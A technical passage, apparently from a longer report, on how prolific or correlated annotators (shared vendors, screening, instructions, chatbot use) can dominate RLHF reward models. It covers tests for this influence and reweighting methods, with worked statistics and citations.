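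Uninformative counts prevent consistent bias but not random error. Suppose a manager assigns the 300 comparisons by lottery, so that preferences cannot affect who does the extra work. The pooled share is then right on average, but any particular result depends heavily on who wins. If people's preference rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this variation alone gives the pooled share a standard deviation of 20 divided by the square root of the effective number of annotators. That is 8.8 points with 5.2 effective annotators, compared with 3.1 points if the 41 people had shared the work equally. Treating all 700 comparisons as independent, as the formula in *Judging with Confidence* does, would give an estimated error of less than 2 points.

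When counts are informative, even a weak correlation can matter if the work is very unevenly spread. The covariance formula can also be written as

pooled share − per-person share = r × SD(p) × SD(n) / mean(n)

where r is the correlation between counts and preferences, and SD is the standard deviation across annotators. With counts as unequal as those in the example, SD(n) / mean(n) is about 2.6. If the standard deviation of preferences is again 20 points, a correlation of only 0.1 moves the pooled share by about 5 points. That would be enough to turn a preference held by 47% into an apparent majority. With equal counts, the last factor is zero and the problem disappears.

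### Heavy and ordinary users of ChatGPT

Only data can show whether counts are informative in practice. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena votes, frequent voters were slightly more likely to reject both answers. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gives more detail on how heavy chatbot users differ from others, but its participants did not compare answers.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud. They classed users as "power users" if, on at least one day, they were among the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in this mode. The control group was a random sample of the mode's users. They surveyed both groups in November 2024 and received 1,743 responses from power users and 2,333 from controls.

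The answers were broadly similar. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to say it had helped them cope with difficult situations, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Controls were slightly more likely to say they relied on it for information and enjoyed casual conversation with it. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. If these attitudes alone determined which answers people preferred, counts would be only weakly informative.

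The two groups differed more in their conversations. The researchers used a language model to check transcripts for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Every sign was more common in power users' conversations than in the controls', and some were more than twice as common.

But power users varied widely. The researchers examined about 6,000 who spoke mainly English with ChatGPT. For most of the signs, most of these users showed them rarely or never, but a small number showed them in over half of their conversations. A developer who compared the average heavy user with the average light user could therefore miss the people whose preferences are most unusual.

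The same paper reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked for at least five minutes a day, and a few participants used it for much longer. People who socialised less at the start of the trial used ChatGPT more, but the correlation was weak (−0.09). Among participants who could choose their own topics, the heaviest users spent a larger share of their conversations on small talk. The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so these patterns don't show what caused the heavier use. However, counts need only a correlation to be informative, and even a weak one can have an effect when counts are very unequal.

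The study has several limits as evidence about reward models. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although the voice mode was at first available only on phones. The language model that checked the transcripts made some mistakes. Most importantly, people who talk to a chatbot a lot do not necessarily rate many of its answers, and someone who seeks emotional support may still prefer the same answer to a tax question as everyone else.

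The findings are most concerning for comparisons of personal or emotional replies. If people who rely on ChatGPT for company prefer warmer replies and also submit more comparisons, the share of all comparisons that favor warmer replies will overstate how much warmth users as a whole want. To test this, a company would need to link each user's comparisons to how much they use the product and check whether heavy and light users choose differently between the same kinds of reply.

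## When many annotators judge as one: vendors, instructions and shared tools

Annotators who judge alike can dominate a reward model even if none of them is prolific. Their agreement may come from something other than the quality of the answers, such as passing the same hiring test, following the same guidelines or using the same AI assistant.

### One main supplier

Developers often get most of their data from one source. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues got about 75% of their data (comparisons and demonstrations combined) from Surge AI's contractors and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. MTurk workers produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Peking University project that used a single local annotation firm.

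The formula for the effective number of annotators also works for suppliers. It gives 1.6 effective suppliers for WebGPT, about 1.5 for Anthropic if the other 20% all came from Upwork, and 1 for Safe RLHF.

A large share of the data from a platform such as MTurk is weaker evidence of uniform judgments than a large share from one vendor, because MTurk workers have no common manager. Dai and colleagues considered MTurk and Upwork but chose a firm because it gave them more oversight, including face-to-face meetings.

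### How correlation shrinks a pool

Suppose that m people each make one judgment, and that any two of these judgments have correlation ρ. Here ρ excludes the agreement that arises because one answer is better. It measures how far members of a pool lean the same way on questions that divide people in general. If one judgment has variance σ², the average of all m has variance

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

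The average of k independent judgments has variance σ² / k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

Equivalent independent judgments = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, it is 10.8, so 50 judgments carry as much information as 4.6 independent ones. Hiring another 450 people from the same pool raises the equivalent number of independent judgments only to just under 5, because that number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

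A correlation of 0.2 is easy to overlook. It means that two members of the pool agree 60% of the time, instead of 50%, on a pair of answers that the public likes equally. If everyone in a pool likes long answers, their judgments push the reward model toward long answers even when they judge different prompts.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper from OpenAI by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), gives a hint of such correlation in practice. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority view of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If the annotators' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time. Shared habits could explain the difference, but so could variation in difficulty, since everyone is more likely to go wrong on a hard pair.

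### Selecting people who agree

A developer can narrow its pool of annotators before anyone starts work. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors on Upwork and through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own, loosely applying a cutoff of 75% agreement (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers also tested how well candidates recognised sensitive content and asked which cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge for, because they wanted a team alert to different groups' preferences.

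Meta set similar tests for Llama 2, its language model. Candidates had to agree with the company's criteria on 80% of the answers in one test and match team members' preferences on more than 26 questions in another (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that it's unclear whether the people who supplied comparisons took these tests.

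A test of this kind can remove one side of a legitimate disagreement. Suppose half the candidates prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and the researchers prefer short ones. The test has 40 ranking questions, ten of which depend on length. Every candidate agrees with the researchers on 80% of the other 30. On the ten about length, candidates who prefer short answers agree 90% of the time and those who prefer long answers agree 10% of the time. If passing requires 75% agreement overall, about 92% of the first group pass and about 2% of the second. The pool is then roughly 97% people who prefer short answers, and no one could tell from their comparisons that the candidates were evenly divided.

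Screening doesn't always make a pool of annotators more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, but the figures provide no evidence that screening increased agreement.

### Common instructions

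Written guidelines can affect thousands of comparisons at once. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this and listed several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty. If they are right, the instruction could have led contractors to reward hedging even if none of them favored it before joining.

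Contractors were also instructed to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages. Researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so one reply could settle the matter for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

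Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they ranked answers separately for helpfulness and safety than when they gave a single overall preference. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on overall preference.

Some of this improvement probably came from asking clearer questions. But a worker who gives one overall preference also has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. With separate rankings, the researchers make that decision when they set the limit on harm during training, so workers' disagreement about the trade-off no longer appears in the data.

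### Quality control

The annotation firm that Dai and colleagues used began with about 200 candidates and kept 70 who matched the researchers' answer keys at least 90% of the time. The firm reviewed each finished batch against the researchers' standards. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and required 90% agreement.

Suppose the researchers check 50 judgments from a batch. An annotator who disagrees with them on one judgment in 20 has a 96% chance of passing. One who disagrees on one in five has a 5% chance, whether the cause is carelessness or a different view of what makes a good answer. Annotators who want their work accepted therefore have a reason to predict the researchers' choices instead of making their own. Dai and colleagues recognised part of this danger and didn't demand complete agreement, partly because that could introduce the research team's biases.

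Other projects check effort more than opinions. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared ways an AI agent might handle private information and explained each choice. A language model flagged vague explanations, and the researchers reviewed the annotators with the most flags. If they confirmed that someone's work was poor, they removed all of it. This leaves more room for dissent, although it favours people whose explanations one language model rates as specific.

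Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement. They largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and hoped that diverse data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The judgments may have been less uniform than in Safe RLHF, but they came mainly from a few very prolific people. Filtering by agreement doesn't necessarily improve the data, though. Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help.

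### The same AI assistant

Annotators who have never met and work for different vendors can still give correlated answers if they ask the same chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier that detects AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the result might not apply to tasks less suited to language models.

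Later measurements vary widely. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) surveyed about 50 people on each of two platforms about drones and privacy. They flagged 8% of participants for suspected AI use on Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, and 83.7% on MTurk. They relied mainly on signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm which answers came from an AI. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

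In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use more directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably increase over time. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 workers.

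About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Workers were paid for nearly all of them, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. The true rate of assistance may be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots.

None of these studies set out to measure the comparisons that train reward models, but a simple model shows how different rates of copying would affect them. Suppose a share a of annotators copy one chatbot's verdict and the rest judge independently. Two randomly chosen judgments then have a correlation of about a². If a is 1%, 50 judgments are equivalent to almost 50 independent ones. At 40%, they are equivalent to 5.7, and at 80%, to only 1.5. As the pool grows, this number approaches 1/a², which is the effective number of annotators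 if the chatbot counts as a single annotator with share a.

Using different chatbots might not make annotators' judgments much more independent. *TaP* (2025) compared preference judgments on 300 prompts and found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while people did so nearly 80% of the time. People and language models also agreed roughly 80% of the time or more, so an assistant will often suggest the answer a person would have chosen anyway, and the loss of independence matters on the pairs where they would differ.

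Developers sometimes plan for annotators to use AI assistance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI judgments, gave its AI judges the human annotators' guidelines without the sentences about using language models. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators had to choose between two actions before seeing an AI-generated analysis of them, and could then revise their choice. A developer who stores both choices can count how often annotators change their minds after seeing the analysis, and use the first choice where independence matters.

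### When a developer wants agreement

A developer who has written a policy usually wants annotators to apply it consistently. If a chatbot must refuse certain requests, a contractor who thinks the rule is too strict should still follow it when labeling. The resulting correlation between annotators' labels is intentional. Nakano and colleagues similarly argue that detailed instructions produce more consistent comparisons and make it clearer what criteria people used.

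If fifty contractors apply a policy perfectly, their labels are good evidence of what the policy requires but almost no evidence of whether users like it, so the developer shouldn't present them as a broad sample of human preferences. Some correlation between annotators is harmful even when the goal is to apply a policy. The whole pool may misread the same sentence, or a vendor's trainers may fill a gap in the guidelines with a rule of their own.

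### Separating the task from the pool

High agreement within one pool can mean that the better answer is obvious, or that the pool has a shared habit. To tell these apart, a developer can give the same pairs to two pools that differ in recruitment, instructions and tools. Agreement between people from different pools reflects the task. If people from the same pool agree more often than that, the excess is evidence of shared habits:

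ρ = (agreement within pools − agreement between pools) / (1 − agreement between pools)

This assumes that the position of the better answer is random and that the two pools have no habits in common. If people agree 72% of the time within pools and 65% between them, ρ is 0.07 / 0.35, or 0.2. At that value, 50 judgments count as about 4.6 independent ones. Averaging the two pools' internal agreement rates helps avoid mistaking one pool's greater care for a shared habit.

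Splitting one pool of annotators into training and test groups can't reveal a habit that they all share. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the excluded group and 72.4% for the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that the models hadn't merely memorised individual contractors' preferences, but all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

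Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with workers from the vendor that supplied its training labels, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks of the labelling process. For one WebGPT evaluation, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors and gave them only minimal instructions. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. This is some evidence that people outside the original pool also liked the model, but it doesn't show how the original instructions affected judgments, because the regular contractors compared WebGPT's answers with different ones.

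### Why weighting people equally is not enough

Under per-person weighting, a pool's share of the total weight equals its share of the annotators. For WebGPT, this would raise Surge AI's share from 75% to 82%, since 46 of the 56 contractors worked through Surge.

Both kinds of concentration fit into one formula. If annotators within a vendor have correlation ρ and those at different vendors have none, then

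Effective number = 1 / [(1 − ρ) × Σ s_j² + ρ × Σ S_v²]

where s_j is annotator j's share of the weight and S_v is vendor v's share. With ρ = 0, WebGPT's effective number is at most 18 under per-comparison weighting, and per-person weighting raises it to 56. With ρ = 0.2, the same change raises it only from at most 5.9 to 6.4.

Giving each vendor half the weight would raise it to 8, but each Upwork contractor would then count 4.6 times as much as each Surge AI contractor. Even 8 is probably too high, because all the contractors worked from the same OpenAI instructions. Reweighting cannot remove a preference that all the annotators share.

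## How to measure whether a few annotators dominate

The effective number of annotators measures how concentrated a dataset is, but a concentrated dataset can still produce much the same reward model as one with labels spread evenly across annotators. Four tests help a developer find out whether a few people changed the reward model. They range from simple arithmetic to retraining the model several times.

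### Averaging over comparisons and over people

The first test compares two averages of any figure that summarises the judgments, such as how often annotators chose the longer answer. The developer averages the figure over all comparisons, then calculates it for each annotator and averages those results, so that each person counts equally. If the two averages are close, differences in volume had little effect on that figure. In the example with 41 annotators, they are far apart, at 61.4% and 41.2%.

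Shuffling the comparison counts among the annotators shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. In the example, 1 shuffle in 41 assigns the 300 comparisons to the one person with unusual preferences. In the other 40, the two averages are about half a point apart. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the whole difference comes from one person, so it is poor evidence about what prolific annotators in general prefer.

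Ghafouri and colleagues ran a check of this kind on PRISM. They found 44 cases in which a participant scored the same answer to the same prompt twice on a 100-point scale, with the scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave 10, 50 and 100 to an identical exchange of greetings, which makes three conflicting pairs. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories by probable cause and calculated the average gap between scores per case and per participant. In the largest category, where they saw no plausible basis for any preference, the average was 36.5 points per case and 36.8 per participant. The two averages differed by less than a point in every category.

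Across all 44 cases, the averages were 35.0 and 33.2. This difference is larger than in any single category and in the opposite direction, probably because weighting by person also changes the weight of each category. Both averages are worth computing within subjects as well as overall.

The result is some evidence, though not strong, that volume need not matter. It covers 44 cases and measures how much people contradicted themselves, not which answers they preferred. PRISM's small quotas also made it hard for anyone to dominate. The test can only find differences in what the developer measures. If a prolific annotator rewards flattery but nobody counts flattering answers, comparing the two averages won't reveal the problem.

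Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts, but this is unrelated to how many ratings each annotator gave. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts, so averaging by rating and by person gives identical results.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated majority votes by groups of five. Drawing voters only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing them from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

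The published figure of 18.6% doesn't match 17 out of 150, which is 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine them. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed about one verdict in nine. Li and colleagues also favored borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to come from the middle three of 11 harm levels, and verdicts on such prompts change easily.

### Testing on people the model has not seen

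Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons set aside at random, so the same people supply both the training data and the test data. In the example, a model that has learned to prefer A gets 61.4% of such a test right, which would not raise concern. But it is right only 40% of the time for each of the forty ordinary annotators, which is worse than chance. In the second test, developers therefore hold out all the comparisons from some annotators, train on the rest, and average the accuracy across the held-out annotators.

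Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for testing language understanding, in which crowdworkers wrote the questions or sentences. MNLI had about 402,500 examples from 380 people, CommonsenseQA about 11,100 from 132, and OpenBookQA about 5,500 from 84. One person wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA examples.

"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) tested whether knowing who wrote an example helps a model predict its answer. Adding the annotator's identifier to each example given to BERT, a language model, raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but chance could explain that increase.

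Next, they trained BERT to guess which of the five most productive annotators, if any, had written an example. The model could often recognize the author without an identifier. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect recognition, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five annotators on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most productive one on OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the top five on MNLI.

Finally, they held out groups of five people who had each written few examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on all five groups was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

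A drop like this could mean that the held-out annotators wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each of the top annotators in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that annotator's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. If the questions had only been harder, a few examples from the same annotator would have helped much less. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because that dataset was much larger and less concentrated.

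These results are old, and they come from text that annotators wrote to match a label, whereas reward models learn from choices between answers. InstructGPT's drop of about 3 points on held-out contractors is a closer guide, but those contractors had passed the same screening as the ones in the training set. A developer who wants a more demanding test can hold out annotators from a different vendor, and can repeat Geva and colleagues' check by moving some of those annotators' comparisons into the training set.

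Even then, a loss of accuracy shows only that the model fits some people badly. It doesn't identify whose comparisons caused the problem.

### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For reward models, the usual target is the loss on a separate validation set:

Influence of comparison i = −(gradient of validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of loss on i)

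A gradient lists how fast a loss changes with each model parameter. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the fitted parameters. A positive result means that giving comparison i more weight would make the model worse on the validation set.

Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a large language model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) approximates it using only products of gradients, and compresses each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and calculating influence took 92 seconds.

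The test used 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with 6.56% of the labels flipped to favour longer answers. The validation set was 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also short. A flipped comparison had a more harmful influence score than an untouched one about 80% of the time. This fell to 71% when the labels were flipped to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers. Other methods that score each comparison reached about 60%.

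The method also found apparent errors in the original data. Human reviewers considered 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. However, the scores depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used a validation set from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. If most of the validation comparisons come from the prolific annotator, that person's judgments will look helpful however unusual they are. Drawing the same number of validation comparisons from each of many people avoids this.

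Min and colleagues scored individual comparisons. To test for dominance, a developer would add up the scores by annotator or vendor, but these sums can be badly wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual effect of removing whole groups of training examples. The two correlated well on a range of real datasets, but the errors were often large, and they showed that the correlation isn't guaranteed.

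The example with 41 annotators shows why the errors grow. With a single pair of answers, the only parameter is the reward gap, and the estimate for removing annotator j becomes

Change in gap ≈ −n_j × (p_j − p) / [N × p × (1 − p)]

For one of the forty ordinary annotators, the formula gives a rise in the gap of 0.0129, and the true rise is 0.0131. For the prolific annotator, it gives a fall of 0.52, but the true fall is 0.87. The formula assumes a small change to the data, but removing the prolific annotator removes 43% of it. Estimates are therefore least accurate for the people a developer is most worried about. They are still useful for deciding whom to examine more closely, since the prolific annotator's estimate is 40 times as large as anyone else's.

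A related method is to find the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would change a conclusion. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to public leaderboards, which fit the Bradley–Terry model to votes and give each AI model one score. They estimated each vote's influence on the difference between two models' scores, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. On about 50,000 votes, this took less than three minutes on a laptop-class processor.

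| Leaderboard | Votes by people | Removals that changed the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. In the two votes that were removed, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, so each has an unusually large effect on the scores. The MT-bench ranking was harder to change, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

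Huang and colleagues found the two votes by deliberately searching for a worst case. Nothing suggests that one person cast both, or that either voter was trying to rig the result. The search can miss a small set of votes that would change the ranking, so finding none doesn't prove that the ranking is stable. A near-tie at the top of a leaderboard is also much easier to reverse than a reward model's general preference for long answers.

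To adapt the method, a developer could group the votes by annotator and find the smallest number of annotators whose removal would reverse a given preference. In the example, that number is one. If it is in the hundreds, no small group is responsible for the result.

### Retraining without one annotator or vendor

The most direct test is to remove one annotator's comparisons, retrain the reward model, and see what changes. Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data can differ. The developer should first train several models on the full dataset to measure this variation. The developer should also train models with the same number of comparisons removed at random, to measure how much of the change comes from having less data.

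In the example, removing 300 comparisons at random would typically move the gap by less than 0.1, so the smaller dataset can't explain the drop of 0.87 after removing the prolific annotator. In a real project, the random removals should also match the annotator's mix of subjects. Otherwise, the model may change because it has lost most of its data on one subject, such as contract law.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) offers a partial precedent, an experiment that split a preference dataset into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each. The researchers grouped comparisons by preference strength, meaning how much higher other reward models scored the answer annotators chose than the one they rejected. Models trained on the weakest part did worse than random guessing on the validation set, while those trained on the strongest comparisons performed well.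 Different parts of one dataset can therefore produce very different reward models, but the experiment didn't test whether this happens when the data is split by annotator.

Removing a whole vendor's data can reveal a shared habit that removing one annotator at a time would miss. Suppose a vendor's 50 annotators supply half the data, in equal amounts, and prefer long answers 90% of the time, while everyone else prefers them 40% of the time. The reward gap in favour of long answers is 0.62. Removing any one of the 50 lowers it by about 0.01, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Removing all 50 lowers it by 1.02 and reverses the preference.

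This becomes difficult when one vendor supplied most of the data. Without Surge AI's contractors, WebGPT would have lost about three quarters of its dataset, and a model trained on the rest might have been worse simply because it had less data. A fairer comparison would be to train a separate reward model on each vendor's data, using samples of equal size on similar prompts.

The retrained models should score the same fixed set of answer pairs. Counting the pairs whose order reverses is a good start, because two models can rank answers the same way even if one gives larger score gaps throughout. The size of a gap is also a poor guide to whether annotators agreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar gaps to pairs that divided annotators and pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every annotator's label. If a gap stays large after one annotator's labels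 are removed, the remaining annotators may still disagree.

The last step is to train a chatbot against each reward model with the same settings and compare the chatbots' answers on features such as length and refusal rate. In the example, with a weak KL penalty (k = 10), removing the prolific annotator's data would cut the chatbot's use of style A from 99% to 2%. The test shows only that an annotator changed the model, and the change may have been an improvement, so people from outside the original pool should judge which chatbot is better.

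Retraining the reward model without each annotator in turn would take a lot of compute. A developer can retrain fewer times by using comparison counts and influence estimates to choose a few annotators to remove, and then removing each vendor in turn.

### Identifiers and privacy

To apply any of the four tests to people, the developer needs an annotator identifier on every comparison, and many datasets leave it out. For instance, the leaderboard records that Huang and colleagues describe contain only the models' names and the user's verdict, so a developer can remove individual votes but can't identify and remove all the votes from one person.

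Tests on vendors also need a vendor identifier. Recording which version of the instructions each annotator followed helps distinguish a change in guidelines from a difference between people. Dates and identifiers for prompts and answers make it possible to find repeated judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used datasets rarely contain repeated judgments by the same person.

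The identifier can be a random code instead of a name, and the vendor can keep the list that links codes to people. But the code has to stay the same across projects, or one prolific person will look like several occasional ones. This creates a privacy problem, because a stable code links all of a person's judgments, and thousands of choices about politics, religion or health may reveal a good deal about their views.

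Removing the codes before publication doesn't fully solve this. Geva and colleagues' model recognised prolific annotators from their writing alone, and in projects such as Anthropic's the annotators also wrote the prompts. Prolific annotators matter most to these tests, and they are also the easiest to recognise this way because they have written the most text.

The tests don't require demographic details, which add to the risk. Li and colleagues collected 10 demographic variables and 21 psychological measures from each annotator, including income, political affiliation and sexual orientation. Together, these could identify someone among 100 people. Such details help researchers study why groups disagree, but they are a poor substitute for an identifier. In one of Li and colleagues' models, annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included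 interactions between traits.

A developer can reduce the risk by running the tests internally and publishing only the results. Outsiders could learn a lot from the effective number of annotators, the averages computed both ways, and the largest change from removing one person or vendor. They would have to trust the developer's calculations unless an independent auditor had access to the coded data.

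## Reweighting and capping by annotator

A developer who has kept annotator identifiers can reduce the influence of prolific annotators without collecting new data by giving each of their comparisons less weight in the loss. The weights are simple to calculate, but deciding whether all annotators should have the same total weight is harder because some judge better than others.

### Weights between the two extremes

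If annotator i supplied n_i comparisons, one family of weights gives each of those comparisons

w_i = n_i^(−α)

where α lies between 0 and 1. The annotator's total weight is then n_i^(1−α). With α = 0, every comparison has a weight of 1, which is per-comparison weighting. With α = 1, every annotator has a total weight of 1, which is per-person weighting. In between, people who judge more still count for more, but less than proportionally. With α = 0.5, doubling one's weight takes four times as many comparisons.

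A cap doesn't affect annotators with up to c comparisons and holds the total weight of anyone above that limit at c. Each comparison from annotator i therefore has weight w_i = min(1, c / n_i), where n_i is the number of comparisons that annotator made.

In the example with 41 annotators, α = 0.5 gives the prolific annotator a total weight of √300, or 17.3, and each of the others √10, or 3.2. The prolific annotator's share of the weight falls from 43% to 12%, and the share preferring A becomes 0.12 × 90% + 0.88 × 40%, or 46.0%, so B now scores higher. Any α above about 0.32 puts B ahead, as does any cap below 100 comparisons.

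Unequal weights have a cost, because comparisons with little weight do little to average out random error. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for how many equally weighted observations would be as precise as the weighted ones:

Kish's sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where both sums run over comparisons. This is the formula for the effective number of annotators, applied to comparisons instead of people.

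| Weighting | Prolific annotator's share of weight | Share preferring A | Reward gap | Kish's sample size | Effective number of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (per comparison) | 42.9% | 61.4% | +0.465 | 700 | 5.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 12.0% | 46.0% | −0.160 | 504 | 29.5 |
| Cap of 30 | 7.0% | 43.5% | −0.262 | 459 | 37.7 |
| α = 1 (per person) | 2.4% | 41.2% | −0.355 | 420 | 41 |

Per-person weighting makes the 700 comparisons worth about 420, which looks like a loss of 40% of the data. But the effective number of annotators rises from 5.2 to 41, and both numbers affect the error. If people's preference rates have variance τ² and a single choice by a given person has variance σ², then, as long as counts are unrelated to preferences,

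Variance of the weighted share = τ² / (effective number of annotators) + σ² / (Kish's sample size)

Suppose again that preference rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that τ² is 0.04 and σ² is about 0.20. Switching from per-comparison to per-person weighting then reduces the typical error from 8.9 points to 3.8. If people differed only by random error, the same switch would raise the typical error from 1.9 points to 2.4, an increase about a tenth the size of that reduction.

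Some developers might prefer to enforce a cap by deleting data. Keeping 30 of the prolific annotator's comparisons and deleting the other 270 leaves 430 in total. Keeping all 300 at a tenth of their weight gives the same share preferring A on average, but with an effective sample size of 459.

### People who judged only once

Per-person weighting works well in the example because nobody supplied fewer than 10 comparisons. At α = 1, Kish's effective sample size equals the number of annotators multiplied by the harmonic mean of their counts, and a few very small counts sharply lower the harmonic mean.

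Suppose 100 people make 100 comparisons each and another 900 make one each. The 900 supply 8% of the data, but weighting each person equally gives them 90% of the weight and reduces the effective sample size from 10,900 comparisons to about 1,110. With α = 0.5, which weights each comparison by 1/√n for an annotator who made n comparisons, the effective sample size is 3,610. Weighting accounts equally also gives more influence to anyone who splits their work across several accounts, which matters most on public sites.

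Statisticians handle small counts with a random-effects model, which treats each person's preference rate as a draw from a population of rates. A person's observed rate then has variance τ² + σ²/n_i, and the most precise average weights each person by the inverse of this. Up to a constant, that gives

Total weight of annotator i = n_i / (n_i + k), where k = σ² / τ²

With the figures above, k is 5. Someone with one comparison gets a weight of 0.17, someone with 10 gets 0.67, and someone with 300 gets 0.98. The weight grows quickly and then levels off because after a few dozen comparisons the developer knows what this person tends to prefer, and further comparisons add little information about other people. In the example, the share preferring A is 41.8%.

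The developer can also use shrinkage, which moves each person's observed rate towards the overall average, and moves it further the fewer judgments that person has made. A newcomer whose only vote was for A would have an estimated rate of about 51%, not 100%. The plain average of these adjusted rates, with each person counted once, is exactly the weighted average above.

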